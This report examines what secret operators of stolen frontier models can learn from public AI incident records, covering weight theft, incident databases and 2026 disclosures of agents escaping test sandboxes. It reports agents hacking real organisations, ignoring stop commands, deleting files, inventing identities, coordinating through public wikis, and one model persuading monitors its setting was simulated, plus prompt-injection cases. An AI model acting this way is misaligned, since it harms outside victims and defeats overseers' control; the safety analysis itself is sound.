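# What secret operators of frontier AI models can learn from public incident reports, and what their silence costs

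## Who secret operators are and why they cannot report

An AI incident report is a public account of a case in which an artificial intelligence system caused harm or nearly did. Journalists, users, researchers and AI companies write these reports, and a few organisations collect them. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from anyone. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that finds AI incidents in the news. These collections, the news stories behind them and the disclosures that AI developers publish make up the public record of AI failures. As in aviation, the idea is that people who run similar systems can read about what went wrong elsewhere and make changes before the same thing happens to them.

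Anyone can read public incident reports, including people who never contribute one. A secret operator is a person, firm or state body that runs a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) while hiding that it has the model. Such an operator can study every published failure of the model, but it would reveal itself by publishing one of its own. The original developer is the company that trained the model and still runs or supports it openly. A declared operator is anyone who is known to run the model and could report a failure, such as a paying customer.

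### Weights, and how a copy gets out

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. According to RAND, a US research institute, they encode the model's core capabilities. Anyone who copies the file of weights can run the model with some fairly ordinary software and enough suitable chips, while the developer still has the original file.

A thief who copies a model's weights does not get its external safeguards unless he steals or rebuilds them separately. These are the classifiers that screen requests and answers, the monitors that check the logs afterwards, and the rules about who may use the model. The copy does include safeguards trained into the weights, such as habits of refusing certain requests. But *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, points to work in which relatively few examples of further training removed these habits and left the model's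 abilities intact.

Training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which gives people a motive to steal one instead. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a security firm's summary of the study it wrote with RAND, counts 38 ways of attacking the weights and grades attackers from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations. An outsider can break into the developer's network, an employee can take a copy, or a copy can be stolen from a company that hosts the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

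Distillation differs from weight theft because it involves training a new model on an existing model's answers, without using its weights. US agencies say that six China-based AI firms did this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The distinction matters to readers of incident reports because some failures are model-specific, meaning they come from one model's weights and not from AI systems in general. Someone with a stolen copy has the same model the report describes, though perhaps in a different setting. A distilled model has its own weights, so it may or may not share the failure.

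### Why a report would expose its sender

A useful incident report is detailed. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) describes a proposed template for recording the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the surrounding context.

Suppose a group runs a stolen model as an agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, and the agent deletes a server's backups while tidying up. An honest report would include the model, the date, the task and the tools the agent had. The original developer could compare these details with its own logs and customer list. If nothing matched, it would ask who else had the model. This check is faster when the model is more restricted. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, first offered its Claude Mythos Preview to more than 40 firms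 and institutions, according to Tech Brew (2026), and a company can contact 40 partners in a few days.

Anonymity gives a secret operator little protection, because the report still reveals a copy of the model that nobody can account for. Omitting details protects the operator more but makes the report much less useful. An operator could safely report that "a language model deleted some backups", but other operators would learn almost nothing from it. A fuller report also prompts follow-up questions about the version, the instructions and the logs, and each answer reduces the number of people who could have sent it.

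All of this is inferred from incentives, since no secret operator of stolen frontier weights has come to light and nobody has been able to watch one decide whether to report. The argument also has a gap, because outsiders harmed by the model can report the harm themselves, which puts the failure in the public record without the operator's help. But the victims would probably not know which model had harmed them, so a failure specific to that model would be recorded as the work of an unidentified AI system.

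### Lawful operators who also stay silent

Armed forces, like thieves, can run powerful models and publish nothing about what goes wrong. In June 2026 the US military said it would stop relying on a single AI provider and give its "warfighters" a range of systems (Fortune, 2026). The public knows the military uses such models, but their failures can stay classified.

Private firms can run open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on their own machines. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, reported in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had used the open-weight model GLM 5.2 to investigate an attack on itself. It ran the model on its own infrastructure, so none of the attacker's data left its systems. If Hugging Face had not disclosed this, GLM's developer would have had no log of the work.

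AI companies are also heavy users of their own models, sometimes before any outsider has them. Anthropic wrote in a risk assessment that its staff used Mythos Preview heavily for coding, generating data and other agentic work. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* quotes the same assessment as saying that the company deployed the model internally first, then released it to a few outsiders. The public learns of failures in that first period only if the company publishes them. KQED reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers to have disclosed that models escaped containment, and added that the silence of Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others does not show that nothing similar happened there.

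These operators may have legal or commercial reasons to say nothing, but they could report a failure without revealing a theft. An investigator also knows whom to ask, and can sometimes learn how much they use the model. The exposure is the amount of use in which a failure could have happened, counted for example in agent runs. It is needed to calculate a failure rate, since ten failures in a thousand runs is a rate a thousand times higher than ten in a million. The reporting probability, the chance that a failure enters the public record, may be low for a military or a private firm. For a secret operator it is close to zero, and the exposure is missing from everyone's count as well.

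A state body that runs a model under an announced contract is a declared operator, though one that keeps its failures to itself. It becomes a secret operator when it runs a copy that nobody knows it has, whatever its own country's law says.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The number of failures in the record depends partly on what its keepers count. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm: injury or damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. It defines an AI hazard as an event that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident".

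The AI Incident Database defines an incident differently, as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system is "implicated", as quoted by Sidhu and colleagues. Near misses and unproven allegations therefore count as incidents there.

An invented example shows the difference. A freight company uses an agent to clear old files from its servers, and the following happens over three days.

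| Event | OECD wording | AI Incident Database wording |
|---|---|---|
| Monday: the agent deletes live customer orders | Incident | Incident |
| Tuesday: it issues the same command, and a new permission setting blocks it | Hazard | Incident (near harm) |
| Wednesday: an engineer finds that it could also delete the payroll files, which it has never touched | Hazard | Probably outside the definition |

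Under the OECD wording, there are one incident and two hazards; under the database's wording, there are two incidents. A tally of the damage should include only Monday, but an assessment of the model should include Tuesday too, because the model made the same mistake on both days and only the permission setting differed. Someone with a copy of the model would learn as much about it from Tuesday's report as from Monday's. However, Tuesday's near miss is less likely to be reported. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

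### What is known about real cases

Because the OECD's definition of an incident covers intellectual property, the theft of an AI developer's files can count as an incident before anyone has used them. The OECD's monitor applied the definition this way to a theft from the French developer Mistral, in its entry *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026). A group called TeamPCP had taken 450 repositories. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* describes about 5 gigabytes of source code for training, testing and delivering models, offered for around $25,000. Mistral confirmed that the attackers had contaminated one of its software development kits, and said that its core systems and user data were unaffected. Neither account lists model weights among the stolen files.

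The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. No confirmed theft of a frontier developer's finished weights appears to have become public in 2026 either.

The nearest documented case is the breach of Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers. On October 6, 2026, the company discovered that somebody was misusing its internal credentials. Its first notice reported no sign of unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets, according to 林 (2026), *警惕AI資安風險*, a Taiwanese news report. A month later, the company confirmed that the breach had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). 林 takes "incomplete models" to mean incomplete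 model weights. None of the reports identifies the weights as a frontier developer's.

So the absence of a confirmed theft is evidence, but not very strong evidence, because a careful theft that harmed nobody could stay out of the public record. Fireworks needed weeks to establish what the intruders had reached. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of how the company designed its technology. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* recounts that OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public, who learned of it from the press the following year. California's reporting law lists weight theft as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury.

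Hidden use of a frontier model has been documented at least once. On April 21, 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) described a handful of people in a private online forum who had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted because it could enable dangerous cyberattacks. They gained access on April 7, the day Anthropic announced the restricted release. According to Fortune (2026), one member worked as a contractor for Anthropic, and the group guessed the model's location using information that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. The Next Web reported that the group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Bloomberg's source, as cited in SiliconANGLE (2026), said they had used the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity purposes. Anthropic said that it was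 investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence of any effect on its own systems.

These people could use the model but did not have its weights. Every request went to a service that Anthropic or its vendor could log, screen and switch off. The group knew this, and according to Tom's Hardware it tried to keep Anthropic from noticing so that it would not lose access. If the model failed while they were using it, Anthropic had at least a chance of finding the failure in a log. When a thief runs stolen weights on their own machines, the developer has no such log and cannot switch the model off. The case does support the point about exposure in one respect, because Bloomberg's source feared reprisal and asked for anonymity just to talk about the access, not about any failures.

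The same distinction applies to criminals who hijack companies' accounts with AI providers and resell access. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, cites Google's investigators as saying that victims have been charged more than $100,000 in a single day. These victims can see the charges on their bills, but nobody is billed when someone runs stolen weights on his own chips.

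### Three questions for every case

There is so little direct evidence about secret operators that most of what can be said about them has to come from related cases. These are failures that developers did publish, reports with details held back, and industries and governments that learned from other people's accidents. For each case, the questions are what a secret operator gains from the published reports, what it still lacks after reading them, and what others lose because it reports nothing.

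If the freight company publishes a report of Monday's deletion, a secret operator with the same model is warned and can remove its own agent's permission to delete before anything happens. But it still doesn't have the full log or any filter that the original developer has since put in front of its own service, and it can't ask the company questions. If the secret operator's agent then finds a way around the permission setting, nobody will tell the freight company, which relies on the same setting.

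## What the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor tell an outside reader

The freight company's report of Monday's deletion helps other operators only if they can find it. The two best-known places to look are the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Both rely on published accounts, usually from news outlets, so a report kept in the company's own files would appear in neither. Their usefulness to a safety researcher or a secret operator depends on which events they include and how much the entries explain about causes.

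### How the AI Incident Database works

McGregor (2026), the founder of the AI Incident Database, recalls in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* starting work on it in late 2018 because companies were repeating one another's AI mistakes and had no shared record to learn from. Contributors submit published reports, and editors decide whether each one describes a new incident, one already on file, or nothing that qualifies.

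Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 5,866 submissions to the AI Incident Database by the spring of 2026. Of these, 4,932 came from 123 named people and the rest from an unknown number of anonymous contributors. Most were news articles, with some academic papers, court filings and social media posts. Most contributors come across incidents in their ordinary reading rather than searching for them, so the database partly reflects what a fairly small group of people reads.

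The editors of the AI Incident Database group all reports of one event under a single numbered incident. They write a title and a short description, and name the alleged developer, the deployer and the people harmed. Several classification schemes sort the incidents by sector, type of harm, area of risk and whether the failure arose in development or in use. One scheme also assigns a technical cause from public information. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, cite a Korean chatbot that made offensive remarks about minorities, which the database attributes to "distributional bias". They argue that an investigator with more information might trace such a failure to something as specific as the instructions that human raters received during training.

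Entries can appear years after the event. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), an editor's summary of the 148 incidents that the database added from May to July 2026, includes a wrongful arrest from June 2021. The same batch has many entries from Kosovo because Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated election videos there, then searched the local press for earlier cases that foreign media had missed. Atherton asks readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

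### How the OECD monitor works

The OECD's monitor relies on software for most of what the database's editors do by hand. The OECD introduced the present process in November 2024 and describes it in five steps:

1. Event Registry, a news-monitoring service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". The monitor retrieves the events that carry AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day.
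2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads the summary of each event and discards those that seem irrelevant. A larger model, GPT-4o, labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
3. The models classify the individual articles in the same way, and the event takes the most common label. If two of an incident's three articles look like hazards, it becomes a hazard.
4. A third model, o3-mini, writes the title and summary and fills in details such as the country, severity and type of harm. It works from three articles, which the software picks from highly ranked outlets.
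5. The software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The monitor adds new articles to an event for four days, and articles published later will probably start a separate entry. This is a problem for AI failures because coverage of one incident can continue for months or years as lawsuits and trend stories follow the first reports. Mengesha and colleagues encountered this problem when they searched the monitor for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries for 2025, but three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories about the trend.

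The OECD does not verify what the news articles report, and the machine-written text adds mistakes. In a November 2026 entry about cybercrime in Hyderabad, the summary describes attacks "resulting in significant financial fraud", but the explanation underneath classes the event as a hazard on the grounds that no harm has yet occurred.

The classifier has changed since the OECD wrote its description. The November 2026 explanations in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* refer to two more categories, "Complementary Information" and "Beneficial Use". The OECD may have replaced the language models too, since the ones it names date from 2024 and early 2025.

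Progress on open submissions is less visible. The OECD planned to let people report incidents directly, using the 29 criteria in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. In November 2026, the monitor's main page still described it as a monitor of media reports and showed no way to submit anything. So for now, a failure can't get into the monitor unless a news outlet covers it.

The OECD's description also gives two different daily totals, about 10 incidents and hazards in one place and an average of 30 in another. The monitor's actual growth falls between them. The OECD listed about 14,136 entries when the newest dated from March 28, 2026, and about 18,935 when the newest dated from November 10, a net gain of about 21 a day. The rate was much the same in the last three weeks of that period, which began with about 18,515 entries. The higher figure might count events before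 the software merges duplicates, and the lower one might be out of date, but the OECD does not explain the difference.

### How many entries concern AI agents

In the spring of 2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, and the OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. A reader can download the whole database, while the monitor allows downloads of up to 100 results at a time. But someone who wants to know how a frontier model misbehaves as an agent will find much less than these totals suggest. Atherton sorted the 148 new entries from May to July by theme:

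| Theme | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Scams, impersonation and fraud | 27 | 18% |
| Political influence and manipulation | 25 | 17% |
| Errors in court filings, policy papers and journalism | 19 | 13% |
| Robotaxis, robots and other physical systems | 18 | 12% |
| Sexual images and abuse | 12 | 8% |
| Privacy, reputation and other fake media | 12 | 8% |
| Agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse | 11 | 7% |
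| Chatbots and self-harm, violence or delusion | 11 | 7% |
| Policing, civil rights and public decisions | 8 | 5% |
| Jobs, prices and profiling | 5 | 3% |

Even the 11 entries on agents and cybersecurity cover different kinds of incidents. At least three are about people who reportedly used AI to attack others, by building phishing sites, spreading ransomware or breaking into a cloud account for extortion. In another, a user on X reportedly sent a prompt in Morse code that got a trading bot linked to Grok to transfer $200,000 in tokens. Only a few entries, including two that involve Meta employees, are about agents that went wrong without an attacker.

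The share would probably be higher in other periods. Atherton notes that several important agent incidents from late July missed the cutoff, and the AI Incident Database (2026) reported a pronounced cluster of agent incidents in its roundup for the preceding months. Entries under other themes can also bear on a particular model. Incident 1499, for example, concerns invented quotations in a court filing, reportedly generated by Claude, although anyone holding stolen Claude weights would probably already know that language models invent quotations.

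The monitor has the same problem on a larger scale. When its total stood at about 18,935, it showed ten entries dated November 10, 2026. They included shopping scams with AI-generated influencers, job cuts at the airline Qantas, a forecast of German job losses, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre components. One was about an OpenAI agent that, acting by itself, had breached an Australian health department's website. The breach happened in June, but the entry was dated November because Australia's prime minister had just announced an AI regulator in response. Anyone who used these dates to count agent failures by month would put that one five months too late.

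An entry from the day before is closer to the freight company's case. Claude deleted a year of a law professor's lecture notes and the syllabus during a routine editing task, and the files were later recovered. The entry identifies the product and the task but gives no model version, instructions or explanation of why it happened, so someone with a copy of Claude would learn from it mainly to keep backups.

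### What one entry leaves out about the cause

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) contains more information about causes than most incident reports. Summer Yue, the director of AI alignment at Meta, connected her inbox to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that carries out tasks for a user. She told the agent to ask for approval before acting, but it tried to delete her emails without asking. It ignored her repeated commands to stop until she ended the process on the Mac mini where it was running.

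Yue said the agent had lost her instruction during context compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long task the software around the model condenses the earlier part of the conversation, which can drop a rule given at the start.

Anyone who runs agents, openly or in secret, can conclude from this that an approval rule belongs in the agent's permissions, where compaction cannot remove it. But the explanation is one user's account in a single news story, and it does not establish what went wrong.

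Ezell and colleagues divide the possible causes of an agent's failure into three groups. System factors come from how developers trained and built the agent. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information it met along the way. The third group consists of what they call cognitive errors, as when an agent overlooks an instruction or misunderstands it. They then list the evidence an investigator needs to tell these apart, and Incident 1542 contains little of it:

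| Evidence needed, according to Ezell and colleagues | What Incident 1542 contains |
|---|---|
| Activity logs: the instructions, the text the agent read, its written reasoning, its actions and their times | A paraphrase of the approval rule and the stop commands |
| System documents and access: the model, its version and settings, recent changes, and a way to rerun it | The name OpenClaw, with no underlying model or version |
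| Tool information: what each tool allowed, its version, its state and any errors | An email inbox, with no permissions or error messages |

The missing details matter because Yue's explanation leaves two possibilities open. If the software dropped the rule when it condensed the conversation, other models running on the same software could fail in the same way. If the software kept the rule and the model did not follow it, the failure may be specific to that model. Someone who runs the model with different software would need to worry mainly about the second case. The entry does not include enough detail to show which happened, and it does not name the model.

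Even the outcome is unclear, because the database describes the agent as attempting to delete emails, while the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that it deleted hundreds.

Investigators who want to reconstruct an incident may need access to the version of the model that failed. A secret operator with stolen weights has a copy of the model, which most readers lack. If its copy is the version that failed, it could rerun the failure from a report that contained the instructions, the tools and the surrounding text. Public entries rarely include these, so it would usually have to guess at the setup.

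Asking a developer for the logs later may not work. Ezell and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 policy of keeping most inputs and outputs for 30 days, or for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. The AI Incident Database's entry for Incident 1542 dates from June 18, 2026, 115 days after the event. Under a 30-day policy, a developer would have deleted its records of the run by then unless somebody had asked it to keep them.

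Even a well-publicised incident can lack the evidence needed to explain it. Researchers showed in 2025 that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, known as EchoLeak, and public advisories described what had happened. According to Ezell and colleagues, outsiders still couldn't tell whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's own or had recognised that they weren't and followed them anyway.

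### Where a secret operator's failure drops out

Mengesha and colleagues describe the path into a public database as a series of filters. Someone has to be able to detect the harm, attribute it to AI and keep a record of it. The record then has to reach a person who reports it, the database has to capture the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition. If each of these six filters let through half of the failures that reached it, fewer than 2% of all failures would end up in the database.

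The other entry involving Meta employees shows how an internal failure can become public. In AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* (2026), an engineer asked an internal agent to analyse a colleague's technical question. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), the agent posted its answer on a company forum without approval. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours staff could see company and user data they had no permission to view. Meta detected the problem, knew an agent was involved and wrote an incident report. The public heard about it because The Information had seen that report and some internal messages. Meta then confirmed the event and said nobody had mishandled user data.

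Part of the incident's cause was left out even after the story became public. Meta's spokesperson stressed that the agent had only given an answer and that an employee had acted on it without further checks. The summary in OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) omits the employee, so the agent appears to have exposed the data by itself. The explanation below it attributes the event to "Meta's OpenClaw", although Meta had said only that the tool was similar to OpenClaw.

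Suppose a secret operator's agent either wipes the operator's own research files or, while collecting data for a task, gets into a clinic's booking system and corrupts it.

| Filter | The agent wipes the operator's files | The agent corrupts the clinic's bookings |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The operator notices | The clinic notices |
| Attribution | The operator knows which model did it | The clinic probably suspects a human intruder or a software fault |
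| Recording | The operator's logs, if it keeps them | The clinic's files and perhaps its insurer's |
| Disclosure | The operator tells nobody | The clinic may tell patients, a regulator or the press |
| Capture | Nothing to capture | Unlikely, unless the coverage mentions AI |
| Definition | Would fit, as harm to property | Would fit, if anyone knew that AI was involved |

The operator may understand the loss of its own files better than any journalist could, since it has the logs, the instructions and the model, but it does not disclose what it knows. People do report the clinic's failure, but as an ordinary computer problem, without attributing it to AI. The OECD's monitor retrieves only events with AI-related tags, so a story about a broken booking system would probably never reach its classifier.

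A victim's report would get the failure recorded if it included evidence of AI. The clinic might hire a security firm that finds the agent's instructions on a server or recognises a pattern of activity that no human intruder would produce. An incident can be recorded without anyone identifying the operator. Incident 1578 in the AI Incident Database, for example, concerns a ransomware operator, reportedly driven by a language model, that appears only under the nickname JADEPUFFER. But such an entry helps people who study AI-assisted crime more than people who study a particular model, unless the investigators also identify the model.

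The failures that get in this way are unlikely to be typical. Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to favour sudden, dramatic harm to English-speaking victims who have resources and speak up, and to miss slow or diffuse harm in places that journalists rarely cover. A secret operator's near misses would be even harder to find, because there is no victim to report them. If a permission setting had stopped the agent before it reached the clinic, only the operator would know. Mengesha and colleagues found the same difficulty with deliberate attacks, because attackers don't disclose them and failed attempts go unreported. They could not tell from public data whether AI-enabled cyberattacks were becoming more or less harmful relative to exposure.

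### Why companies also keep failures to themselves

Companies that run AI openly keep most of their failures out of the databases too. McGregor hoped that companies and governments would collect and share incidents, but writes that after eight years this has not happened as intended.

McGregor's explanation for companies' silence is liability. A person who sues for damages under tort law must establish a harm, and an incident report is a written account of one. The person's lawyers can demand the report during discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents. A detailed, honest report is the most useful for preventing another failure, but also the most useful to those lawyers. McGregor expects the pressure to grow. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while roughly 2,000 other suits awaited the outcome.

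Many companies instead collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints, bug reports and notes on flaws in a model. McGregor advises them to have their own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to their liability. This may well make a company's products safer, but other companies and secret operators would see at most a changed product, with no account of the failure that led to the change.

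The public record would be thin even without secret operators, whose silence accounts for only a small part of what is missing. Unlike a secret operator, though, a company that says nothing in public can still send a bug report to the model's original developer, who can then investigate and correct the model. Lawmakers could also make companies more willing to report, for example by limiting the use of safety reports in court, but a secret operator that filed a report would still reveal that it has the model.

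### Why the growth in reports is not a failure rate

The OECD describes both the number of reported incidents and their share of all AI-related events, which can give different impressions of growth. OECD's *AI Incidents* describes an exponential increase, but cautions that incidents in the media and academic publications are probably a small subset of the total. According to *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference talk about the monitor, the number of reported incidents is rising but their share is stable. The monitor's main page showed in November 2026 that the share had gone down.

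All of this can be true if news about AI in general has grown at least as fast as news about incidents. The mix of subjects also changes. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes and finds that some themes' share of the coverage is growing, some themes' share is shrinking, and other themes come and go.

A share of news compares incidents with how much journalists write about AI, not how much people use it, so it is not a failure rate either. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count combines how readily people report, how much they use AI, and how much harm each use causes. In their chatbot study, they estimated that harmful conversations rose about 1.7-fold from 2024 to 2025 while the relevant conversations tripled, so the harm per conversation fell.

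They treat the databases as a lower limit, reasoning that the true harm cannot be less than what is on record. This works reasonably well for a broad type of harm, once someone has removed the duplicates. It is much harder for a single model, because entries such as Incidents 1471 and 1542 don't identify the model the agent was running.

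## The 2026 disclosures of AI models breaking into outside systems during tests

When AI developers disclose an incident, they usually name the model that failed, so their disclosures are more useful than most database entries to someone with a copy of that model. Between July and September 2026, four AI companies and a British government institute disclosed or confirmed that models had attacked real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. Readers can use the dates to trace how one disclosure led to others, and to estimate what the public would not have learned if the first company had kept quiet.

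Most of the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden information. Developers run them before release to learn how much a model could help an attacker. They usually turn off the classifiers that would block hacking, because these would hide what the model can do.

### From one victim's report to a series of disclosures

On July 16, Hugging Face reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its production systems. The company had detected the intrusion itself, reconstructed it from more than 17,000 recorded events and informed law enforcement. It did not know which model the agent used, but thought the attacker had either bypassed the restrictions on a commercial model or used an open-weight model that had none.

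Both guesses turned out to be wrong when OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that its own models were responsible. They were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI had never released. During a hacking test, the models had escaped an environment meant to keep them off the internet, then broken into Hugging Face's servers to look for the answers.

OpenAI had read Hugging Face's report without recognising its own agents in it. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected any OpenAI data. Two days later a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents inside OpenAI's own systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, its staff connected the two events on July 20, after they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials,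 and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own tests, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic began the search on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and by July 24 had found three incidents in 141,006 runs. In each, a Claude model had reached the internet during a test built by the security firm Irregular and broken into a real organisation. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but the connection was open. One model reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Another published malicious software in a public code library, and 15 real systems installed it.

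Anthropic notified the three organisations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. It had managed to reach two of them, and neither had noticed anything. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name the organisations.

The figure of 141,006 is valuable because incident reports rarely say how many runs could have produced an incident. The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. That count was incomplete, because in August Anthropic found another set of transcripts with internet access that its search had missed. These contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In a later assessment, Anthropic describes widening the search to about 481 million transcripts, which turned up the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. The wider search included many kinds of work in which a break-in was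 never likely, so dividing four by 481 million would not give a useful failure rate.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, discovered its own case on July 28, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. It published its *Incident Report* on August 4. In 10 of 122 runs, agents had taken a total of 19 actions that went beyond the test, some of them aimed at real people. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to win over its maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so no model had escaped.

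AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. These counts allow only a rough comparison of the models because the runs were not independent. One agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them.

On the same day as AISI's report, OpenAI (2026) published a post about two incidents that outside testers had found, one of them AISI's. In the other, Irregular had given a fictional target the same name as a real website, and OpenAI's model broke into the real one. Meta followed on August 5, after *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann, The Information) reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had breached a company during a test with Irregular. Irregular called this the "exact same" problem that Anthropic had disclosed the week before (*Meta AI model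 hacks another company during testing*, The Star, 2026).

Google said nothing until September 18, when it confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, again in a test run by Irregular. Irregular said it had notified all the relevant developers in late July, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026). The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google had decided the incidents did not require public disclosure, reasoning that the model had harmed nobody and had stopped each time it found that the target was real. The events could still count as incidents under the AI Incident Database's definition, which includes near harm. KQED had been right to caution that Google DeepMind's silence did not show that nothing had happened there.

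| Incident | When it happened | When the organisation running or supplying the model knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 16 (the intrusion) and July 21 (OpenAI's part in it) |
| Anthropic's first three | From April | July 24 | July 30 |
| Anthropic's fourth | January | August | After August 31 |
| AISI's tests | July 25–28 | July 28 | August 4 |
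| Meta's model at an unnamed company | By late July | Late July | August 5 |
| Gemini at three companies | May | Late July | September 18 |

People outside the companies made further discoveries. *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (Willison, 2026), a programmer's running record of these cases, describes how four researchers found in September that OpenAI's agents had exchanged thousands of messages through public wikis. Three of them then reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a public code library, in May. OpenAI had not disclosed the attack. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its own sites and found unauthorised edits too. In October, Anthropic published another post about its agents' activity on outside websites. The New York Times learned that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department.

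### What a silent reader could copy

People running a stolen model would have good reason to read these accounts closely, because without the developer's external safeguards their setup would resemble the tests more than ordinary use. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during the same exercise could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. Anthropic similarly believes that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what Claude did in the first three incidents.

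If a group with a stolen model had been running its own hacking exercises since the spring, it could read Anthropic's July 30 post and then search its logs for runs that had reached the internet when they shouldn't have. Anthropic's later search shows how to do this without having a model read every transcript. A simple scan first picked out transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which cut the number from 481 million to 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude then read only those. The group would have far fewer transcripts to search than Anthropic did.

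A secret operator could search only the logs it had kept, and someone hiding a stolen model has a reason to delete them. Using the stolen model to review the logs is also risky. Anthropic tested newer monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event. It found that they would have missed the incident in which Mythos 5 published malicious software, because they accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated.

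The group could also check that its test environments were sealed. Anthropic advises verifying every route to the internet before a test begins, watching the logs while it runs, and telling the model which systems it may attack. AISI now requires a reason for giving a test internet access, and checks that the model can solve the task in the intended way.

OpenAI's figures suggest why that last check matters. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another while breaking into Hugging Face. Most of the trouble therefore came from agents stuck on problems that may have had no solution. A secret operator could act on the published numbers alone by dropping such tasks or rewarding its agents for giving up on them.

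A secret operator could also copy rules for its staff. OpenAI now expects people who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A small group can adopt a rule like that in an afternoon if it has someone on call at all hours.

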